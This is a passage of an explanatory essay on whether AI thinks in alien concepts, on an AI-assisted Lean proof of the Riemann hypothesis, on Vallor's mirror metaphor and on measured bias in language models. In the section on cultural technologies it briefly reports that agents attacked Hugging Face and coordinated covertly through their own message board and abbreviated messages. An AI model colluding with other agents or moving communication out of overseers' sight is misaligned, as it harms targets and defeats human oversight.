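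More than 90 per cent of the activity therefore lies outside the J-space, but this does not mean that it represents concepts people lack. The researchers obtained the representations by asking the model about concepts that people can name, and over 90 per cent of each representation still lay outside. In another test, the model continued a sentence with an adjective, as the grammar required, without the word "adjective" appearing in the J-space. The word appeared when they asked which part of speech came next. In the first case, the model was using a human category that it was not about to mention. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many that people express in phrases.

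One tool shows how much information a text can carry from one copy of a model to another, and the other shows which activity inside a model is ready to be put into words. Neither measures whether the model uses concepts that people lack. Both would miss such a concept, but they would also miss much familiar material.

### Whether "alien intelligence" can be tested

The philosophers Millière and Buckner argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that scientists should not call language models an alien intelligence until someone specifies how to test for it. They object that people who use the label usually assume the models are intelligent because their output is impressive, and then use the label to avoid explaining how the models produce it. A model might be repeating answers from its training text, and two systems that behave identically may work quite differently.

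They accept the term more readily in science. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have succeeded by finding features too complicated for people to understand. Biologists can still check whether its predictions are right, but nobody has an equally clear standard for judging a conversation.

Cappelen and Dever are more willing to call AI systems aliens. They complain that science fiction's aliens are hardly alien, and say that people have now built aliens that are "simultaneously alien and familiar". This is a fair description of AlphaZero's chess, but it does not answer the objection, because it offers no way to measure either quality.

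Pierucci and colleagues' procedure replaces a claim about a whole mind with claims about particular patterns of activity, which experiments can check. But the word "adequate" in their definition of an alien concept also needs a test, and prediction could provide one. Suppose researchers label a pattern "violated expectation" and ask people to use the label to guess which new texts will activate the pattern. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, the label is adequate for most purposes. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, while a simple program trained on examples reaches 95 per cent, the label misses some regularity in which texts activate the pattern. Researchers could then train people on the same examples, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters, and measure how much of the gap the training closes.

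## Proofs that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

People may be able to check that an AI system's result is right even if they cannot say how the system reached it. In mathematics the check can be almost perfect, so people can be sure that a statement is true while having little idea why. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs for fifty years, and the most striking case is now the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to prove in November 2026.

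### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border look the same. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries. A computer did the checking, which nobody could have done by hand, and confirmed that each arrangement would allow a still smaller map that needed five colours. There could therefore be no smallest map that needed five colours, and so no such map at all.

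*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide whether to accept a proof, recalls an objection by the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko. Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof let an empirical element into mathematics, since the evidence for part of the proof was that a machine had run and given a certain result.

People worried that the program used to prove the four color theorem might contain a mistake. Georges Gonthier largely settled that in 2005 by getting a proof assistant called Coq to check the whole argument. They also worried that a long list of cases gives little idea of why maps need at most four colors rather than five, and Gonthier's check didn't address that.

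In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof consisted of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" that it was right. Hales and his collaborators finished a fully machine-checked version in 2014.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, which defines a number as even if it equals 2*a* for some whole number *a*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author might write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, use an earlier theorem to rewrite 2*a* + 2*b* as 2(*a* + *b*), and supply *a* + *b* as the whole number that the definition requires. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if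 it follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, earlier theorems or axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.

An author could "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom, so people checking a proof have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and any other on the list is something the author has assumed.

This strictness exposed a gap in a proof by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist. In a 3 × 3 magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same total. Fukui thought he had proved that no such square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought the paper very unlikely to be right and advised him to formalise it in Lean. As he did so, with AI agents typing most of the code, he had to state separately a claim that his sixty pages had passed over. He had shown that a certain expression was not the square of a polynomial,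 but he needed it never to equal a square number. These are different because *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when *t* is 0. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from the missing claim, which Fukui cannot prove.

### The Riemann proof arrives as code

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for real numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

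ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard extension defines the function at every complex number except 1. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The usual formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the prediction for a million is off by at most about 550, and for any larger number *x* the error stays below √*x* × ln *x* / (8π).

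The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines, but no paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics and did not think it right to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

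Specialists could not make sense of his note. One, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), compared it to the writing of an insane person and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four tests for any proof in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its shared library, reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four.

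| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, the shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it |

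Formal proofs show that, given standard set theory, two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran the files through a second kernel, which checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

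A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the zeta function needs one even at *s* = 1, where the sum grows without limit. Mathlib's definitions produced a value there that nobody had chosen. Fukui recounts how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value was zero, Lean would count *s* = 1 as a zero with a real part other than ½, and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false for a trivial reason. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe their work on these definitions in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98. The current formal statement excludes *s* = 1 anyway.

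Alpöge's statements about *L*-functions were his own and needed similar care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that if one "less than" sign were "less than or equal to", the statement would include actual zeros with a real part of 0 and would be false. An error like that is usually noticed because nobody can prove the result. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. For example, a statement covering only zeros with a real part above 1, where the function has none, would be worthless but easy to prove.

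People can guard against this by deriving a consequence that is easier to read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT linked the new theorem to an inequality that Jeffrey Lagarias had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. Then for every whole number *n*,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*

The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A reader can understand this inequality without knowing what a complex number is. If Lean's zeta function had been subtly wrong, the link would probably have failed.

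J. L. Nielsen raised a different objection in a manuscript dated the day of the release, arguing that the proof was invalid because it relied on trivially true conditions. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines that charge. A trivial condition inside a proof may be pointless, but it cannot make the checker accept a false theorem. If an author adds the condition that 1 = 1 to a lemma about *n*, whatever the lemma establishes about *n* still holds. Triviality matters only in the final statement and the definitions it uses, and experts had reviewed those closely.

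### Two weeks of trying to understand it

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, describes the proof as one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with a real part of 0.6. A certain running total over the primes up to *x* would then swing up and down by roughly *x*^0.6. The hard estimate shows that such totals stay below a bound only slightly above *x*^0.5 throughout long stretches that can start arbitrarily far out. When *x* is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, the swings would reach about 10⁶⁰, but the bound would be not much above 10⁵⁰, so no such zero can exist. A symmetry of the function then rules out stray zeros on the other side of ½.

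To prove the estimate, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades, but Claude proposed chaining together a surprising number of them: about √*x* for a sum over the primes up to *x*, or about 1,000 when *x* is a million.

Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers almost at once, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from some estimates that it proves, together with an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. It also takes some inputs from the Lean files.

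On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians eager for an explanation crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared a day later, builds on the original proof, Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation that needs an average of a prime sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). But the derivation depends on an arithmetic bound that Holtz says the paper does not derive.

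Most of the original length was avoidable. At 50 lines to a page and ten pages a day, someone would need about 95 years to read Alpöge's files and less than eight months to read Sernau's compact edition. So the theorem does not look like one of Gödel's, which are short to state but have only enormous proofs. The number of lines is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. In September Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of more than 13 million lines, although number theorists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

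Still, shortening the proof by a factor of 150 has not made it clearer to the same degree. Sernau's "readable" edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Rubinstein and Holtz both stop before proving the arithmetic estimate, which the illustrated guide also identifies as the difficult part. The proof is hard partly because it is so broad. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people know all of that. It also uses a new idea, very long chains of theta lifts. Until someone writes out the estimate for human readers, it will be hard to tell how much of the remaining difficulty comes from new ideas and how much from combining so many old ones.

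Nothing so far suggests that the proof is beyond human comprehension. Its basic definitions come from a library that people wrote and its main tools from mathematics that people developed, so it is a weak candidate for an alien concept. Two weeks is also very little time to understand a major proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and teams of experts needed years to fill in the details. More recently, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts had already unpacked that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

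The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, acknowledged the formal verification in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be very difficult. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still sees value in taking its time because it thinks acceptance should come from understanding as well as correctness.

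### What mathematicians want from a proof

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, had described this situation in a July talk, "Mathematics in the Age of AI". Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises the talk. Tao said that AI is already good at finding and checking proofs, but that people still have to explain them and other mathematicians have to want to use them. Eventually the proofs have to reach textbooks, because engineers and physicists will not dig through recent journals. He worried about "100,000-line proofs" that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people who typed the prompts. He added that much of AI's success in mathematics comes from centuries of work on definitions and textbooks.

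Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that many mathematicians share this concern. They see solving problems as a proxy for their real goal of human understanding. It used to be a good proxy, since hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without learning a great deal about why it was true. If an AI system supplies only the proof, people can have a theorem proved without learning why it is true.

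Sanderson wants the profession to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the sort of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems. At present, whoever explains the arithmetic estimate in the Riemann proof may get little credit.

Some critics deny that Alpöge and Claude produced a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word for arguments that people can share and that give them insight. They can use the word that way, but the Lean files establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever anyone calls them, and that is already useful. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet *L*-functions now hold without that assumption.

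A test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 shows how the generalized Riemann hypothesis can be useful before anyone understands its proof. The test tries small numbers in turn, looking for a "witness" that *n* is not prime. If the hypothesis is true, every *n* that is not prime has a witness no larger than 2(ln *n*)², so about 106,000 trials are always enough for a 100-digit number. Computer scientists can now rely on this limit without knowing what a theta lift is. The practical gain is small, because they have had other workable ways to be certain that a number is prime since the 1980s.

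A checked proof also helps people who want to understand the theorem. As Fukui points out, they can start from a result they know to be true and ask why a particular device works, without worrying that a gap on page 200 will waste their effort. Fukui also believes that a method, such as the chain of theta lifts, can't be applied to another problem until somebody understands it. This may overestimate the need for people. Claude might apply the same method to further problems while mathematicians are still studying the first one, which would leave them further behind.

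### Verified software and the need for a specification

A program is as precise as a mathematical definition, so people can prove theorems about programs too, as they have for the two proof checkers that come with formal proofs of their own. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Understanding matters much less here than in number theory. People who depend on a program want to know that it will not crash, and rarely care about the reasons. But a proof guarantees only the exact property stated in the theorem. For example, a program proven not to crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size could still give a wrong answer, or fail on a longer input.

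People can easily write down the wrong property. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof assistant will confirm that it does. The customer also has to specify that the output contains the same names as the input, each the same number of times. Any program proven to meet both conditions sorts correctly, even if its workings are as tangled as Thompson's evolved circuit.

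Nobody has a specification like this for "acts well". An engineer could require that an AI assistant never send an email without its user's approval, because "send" and "approval" can correspond to definite events in the software. But an approved email may still be cruel or misleading, depending on who reads it, what they already believe and what they do next. No one knows how to define "cruel" or "misleading" in terms of a program's inputs and outputs. An engineer would have to use a proxy, such as a list of forbidden words, and the proof would cover only the list. Proofs can therefore help people control AI only where people can state exactly what they want.

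Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century, yet its translation nearly went wrong because of a single value that nobody had chosen. Good conduct would be harder to translate, because people do not agree on what it is even in ordinary language. Mathlib's statement also had the advantage that experts wrote and vetted it before there was a proof. Fukui advises more scrutiny when whoever proves a statement also chose it, and the same caution would apply to an AI company that proved its system safe by its own definition of safety.

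## The argument that AI is a mirror of humanity

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who described AI tools as mirrors of our minds, thinks AI systems get their values from us. She worked as an AI ethicist at Google before moving to the University of Edinburgh, and she argued for this view in her 2024 book, *The AI Mirror*.

### What the mirror shows

In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares the parts of a language model to the parts of a mirror. The learning algorithm is the polished glass, the training data are the light, and the answers are the image. Light does not change an ordinary mirror, so she asks her audience to imagine glass that reflects better the more light has hit it. The answers sound intelligent because the data came from intelligent people. But she says "a reflection of a mind is not a mind", just as a reflection of a flame does not burn.

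Vallor holds that every technology reflects what somebody thought was worth making. She worries that people take the image in AI for an objective picture of humanity. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review that shares the title of her book, *The AI Mirror*, quote her warning that AI reflects only what people "valued enough to describe or record", and that these people are "not all humans". Someone who wrote nothing, or wrote in a language with few books, is hardly reflected. Technology and Society's *Book Review* finds Vallor most convincing on bias, which researchers have measured in many AI systems.

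The record also comes entirely from the past. Employers and courts use programs that learned from earlier decisions, and Vallor argues that such programs carry the old patterns forward. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes how language models could reinforce today's norms and biases by learning them, reproducing them around the world, and so shaping the text that developers use to train the next models.

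Vallor welcomes some uses of AI as a mirror, such as models that pick out early signs of cancer in medical data that people could not have seen for themselves. She worries, however, that people will treat the mirror's image as a guide to what they could become. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this her most original point. Vallor draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people make themselves by choosing among possible futures, including ones nobody has tried. If they let a program choose by extending old patterns, they give up some of that freedom and get no practice in using it. Vallor compares this to reaching the top of a mountain by riding a robot fired from a catapult, without learning to climb.

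This warning would still apply if AI were nothing like a mirror, because a brilliantly original machine would tempt people to hand over even more of their decisions than a dull one would. A review in the magazine Comment finds Vallor's remedies vague, but reports that she would like AI to be less of a mirror than she thinks it is. She would rather have AI that does things people are bad at than AI that imitates them, because "we already have people to be people".

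### Whether AI has a mind, and whose values it has

Vallor's metaphor implies both that an AI system is not an independent mind and that its values are ours. Either claim can be true without the other. A child has a mind of its own but gets most of its early values from the people around it. Norbert Wiener's imaginary bottle factory had no mind, yet it could ruin its owner by making more bottles than he could sell. Proof that a system has no mind therefore would not show that it will do what people want.

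Most of Vallor's argument concerns minds. In Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), she says that thinking requires experience, and compares thinking without it to water without hydrogen. She does not rule out machine minds in principle but doubts that anyone is building one. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be "superhuman" merely because it solves problems faster. But she agreed with him that it is dangerous to put powerful and unpredictable AI into critical infrastructure. A power grid failure would do the same harm whether or not the AI running the grid had feelings.

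Vallor nevertheless calls the threat from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, "negligible". This is a judgement about AI's abilities, and some evidence supported it in 2024. She told New Humanist that when researchers asked models how to take a goat across a river in a boat, the models proposed a series of pointless trips. They were following a famous puzzle that also involves a wolf and a cabbage. Two years later an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the goat example is no longer a good guide to what AI can do.

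A technology without a mind can still change people's lives. Factory machines changed workers' lives so much that Pope Leo XIII wrote an encyclical about the results, *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

Whether AI has experiences also does not settle who is responsible for it. A dog has feelings, but its owner is still responsible for its bites. However, holding people responsible for AI does not give them control over it, as Wiener's point about the off switch shows.

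### Corporations and the fear of superintelligence

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that what people fear from AI also reflects human behaviour. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed News published in 2017, begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI system that destroys civilisation and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this could not consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave in much the same way. The people who run them are capable of such insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley, in imagining ruthless machines, had created "a devil in their own image".

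Chiang accepted that the fears were probably sincere, but he thought they revealed no real threat, only technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that stars closely resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible. He also pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the theory before technology billionaires took it up, so the fear did not start in Silicon Valley.

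Alexander is right that explaining a fear does not refute it. A woman whose childhood home burned down may worry too much about fire, but her history does not show whether her kitchen is on fire. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* supports them by quoting Chiang's later view that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it.

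On that reading, the comparison makes AI look more dangerous. Alexander notes that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but that the company has no incentive to act on this. So an organisation made up entirely of people can still ignore what people care about. A company run entirely by AI agents would not even have employees who could refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter.

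Chiang also argued directly against the fear, saying that superintelligence was so poorly defined that it could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician whose theorems are too abstract for people to understand. An AI like that mathematician no longer seems so far-fetched. But if nobody can tell which form a superintelligence would take, that is a reason for caution, because some forms are dangerous.

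### Language models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also deny that language models are minds, but compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what other people know. For example, a buyer can learn from the price of copper that it is scarce without learning why, because the price sums up what thousands of people know but loses most of the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is likewise drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. The article describes the chatbot's personality as a storytelling device in the tradition of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

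This comparison explains better than a mirror does how a device with no ideas of its own can transform a society, as print helped to do before the French Revolution. It also draws attention to who gains. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift it into a better grade, and farmers felt cheated. Any summary of a complicated world leaves things out, and people who know what is missing can profit from it.

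The comparison with tools such as library catalogues has held up less well as an account of what AI can do. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) concluded that language models "are not innovators themselves". Farrell and colleagues thought that machines able to find out the truth about the world were possible but still very far off, and that making language models larger would not turn them into agents. Developers have since built agents around them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they discovered one another, set up a message board and worked together through abbreviated messages. James Evans co-wrote both this paper and the one by Farrell and colleagues, and the later paper describes AI as an engine of culture as well as a mirror, because the models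 that people use to study a culture now also act within it.

### The objection from novelty

Vallor says that AI can only return "the shapes of the thoughts we've already had". As evidence, she cites a GPT model that suggested variations on familiar themes when she asked it what kinds of stories nobody had written yet. But few people could answer that question on request either, because describing a new kind of story means starting to invent it.

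Vallor has a better argument about randomness, which she says produces only "a slightly wilder guess" from the same past data. Developers can make a model's output more surprising by raising a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to total 100, which gives about 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The unlikely words now come up more often, but the three words keep the same ranking and the model has learned nothing.

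Wild guesses become much more useful when something tests them, as Adrian Thompson's search for a circuit showed. A language model's first guesses are shaped by human text, but reinforcement learning tests them and steers the model towards whatever works. Suppose that after pretraining a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying a certain approach to a problem. In 50,000 attempts, the chance that it tries the approach at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the approach works, the reward makes the model more likely to try it again, and the model may end up using it routinely.

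The best-known example is Move 37, played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the move. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute it to AlphaGo's training against itself rather than to imitation. Vallor could exclude this case, because she says her metaphor fits best where developers train a model on large amounts of human data. But language models now get both kinds of training, so by her standard they are only partly mirrors.

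A defender of the mirror argument could also say that a new theorem was already implicit in axioms and definitions that people had written down. Arthur Samuel defended his slogan about the checkers program in much the same way. But Turing's answer still holds, because knowing a fact is different from knowing all its consequences. Nobody had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Levent Alpöge did, so AI can return thoughts that people have not already had.

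Human originality also depends on the past. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently within a few years of each other, and that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day. Such coincidences are hard to explain unless inventors work from shared materials. If people can discover new things by rearranging what they inherit from their culture, a machine's reliance on that culture does not rule out its doing the same.

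Vallor may still be right about what AI will do to culture as a whole. Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that scientists who adopt AI complete established lines of research faster but explore a narrower range of questions. But they also report that human Go players made better and more original moves after AlphaGo. The program showed the players something they had not considered, and they studied it.

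### Why new theorems do not imply new values

The best reply to the objection from novelty is that mathematics is a special case. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct regardless of what anyone thinks of it, so a model can far surpass people and still be rewarded accurately. Nobody has such a test for values. Vallor told Nautilus that a leader in the field once said she was probably bad at maths after she tried to explain to him that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's interests conflict and do not fit on a single scale.

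Her point survives the maths. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions American officials who had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Suppose one plan creates 900 lasting jobs and feeds 2,000 families this winter, while another creates 500 jobs and feeds 6,000 families. If feeding a family counts *w* times as much as creating a job, the plans score

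900 + 2,000*w* and 500 + 6,000*w*

The plan that feeds more families wins if *w* is more than 0.1. A computer can work out that figure instantly, but it cannot calculate whether a winter's food for one family is worth more than a tenth of a job, so someone has to decide that.

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model how to behave, they therefore have to get the score from people, through ratings or written principles. This training pulls the model towards what its raters approve of now, so it is much closer to Vallor's mirror than the search for a proof is. The pull is imperfect because the score is a proxy. The same essay gives the example of researchers who try to train a system to make good art by scoring it on the hours people spend watching. The system might learn to make something that holds viewers' attention but that few of them would call good.

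Vallor also believes that only people can make new moral claims, but the written record includes dissent as well as majority opinion. In their speeches, abolitionists and suffragists often argued that their opponents were ignoring principles those opponents already accepted. A language model can construct an argument of that kind, perhaps one that nobody has made before. People would still have to judge it for themselves, because software can't check a moral argument the way it can check a formal proof.

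So AI can produce new mathematics without having new values. This does not show that its values are human, because a system trained on human data can still behave as no person would. Guilbeault and colleagues report how language models play games in which players divide money or choose whether to cooperate. The models are more cooperative than people in some of these games and often reject unfair offers. In openly competitive games they act with more calculated self-interest than people do, and they do badly at games that depend on guessing which convention the other player will follow. Each of these tendencies is familiar, but the combination is unusual enough that Guilbeault and colleagues call it "alien".

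Vallor can accept such results as distortions. *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror* quotes her observation that mirrors "magnify, occlude, and distort" what is in front of them. But if every departure from human behaviour counts as a distortion, nothing an AI system does could be evidence against the metaphor. To make the metaphor testable, researchers have to compare a system's behaviour with the human record it learned from and identify which part of the training caused the difference.

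## How human errors get into AI systems, and how they change on the way

Researchers have made many such comparisons for bias, a consistent lean in a system's answers. Human errors can enter through the text or records a system learns from, the labels that mark the right answers, the quantity its makers tell it to predict, or the ratings people give its output. Each route needs its own correction, and an error may look quite different in the system's output.

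### Associations in the data

Psychologists look for unstated prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. People tend to respond faster when the test pairs a marginalised group with something bad than with something good, even if they believe in equality.

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted this test for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program gives to words according to the other words they appear with. Words that people use in similar ways get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a name's lean towards pleasantness is

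lean = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

A name that averages 0.30 for the pleasant words and 0.22 for the unpleasant words leans 0.08 towards the pleasant ones. A name with averages of 0.24 and 0.26 leans 0.02 towards the unpleasant ones.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) credits Caliskan and her colleagues with showing that embeddings consistently reproduce the biases the human test measures. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a consistent result. One set of embeddings came from 840 billion words of text. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), the researchers also compared American labour statistics with how close female names were to various occupations.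 They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

Some of these imprints are prejudices and others reflect facts, such as that most nurses are women. Developers can't delete every lopsided association, because embeddings are made up entirely of such associations. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that a language model works by using asymmetries in how often words occur together. Without them, it could not assign "surgeon" a higher probability near "hospital" than near "harbour".

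Developers instead use post-training to teach chatbots not to express prejudice, and they succeed on the obvious tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that it did not have enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough. In 98 per cent of cases, it answered that it did not have enough information.

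They then tried an indirect test on GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and 2024. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group names after each. In one trial GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

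A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no bias. A second test asked for decisions, such as which of two job candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. The two tests covered 21 stereotypes with 33,600 different prompts. Bai and colleagues give these averages across the models:

| Stereotype | Association score (neutral is 0) | Biased decisions (neutral is 50%) |
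|---|---|---|
| The words "black" and "white", with bad and good words | 0.71 | 64% |
| Names typical of Black and white Americans | −0.03 | 72% |
| Women and science | 0.30 | 67% |
| Age | 0.42 | 70% |
| Disability | 0.63 | 65% |
| All 21 stereotypes | 0.24 | 65% |

The first two rows show that the association score is only a rough guide to what a model will do. With the words "black" and "white", GPT-4 once assigned all eight bad words to "black" and all eight good ones to "white". With names, the models showed almost no association but made the most biased decisions in the table. Part of the first score may come from phrases such as "black mood" that have nothing to do with race. The association test also used family names such as Johnson and Miller, which reveal little about anyone's race. The score is still somewhat useful, because when GPT-4 took both tests in a single prompt, each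 extra point of association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

Newer models still show this bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the tests to medicine and found bias in all ten models they tried, with an average of 0.61 for race. The larger models showed more bias. They report an average of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and suggest that a model that learns more from text also learns more of its stereotypes.

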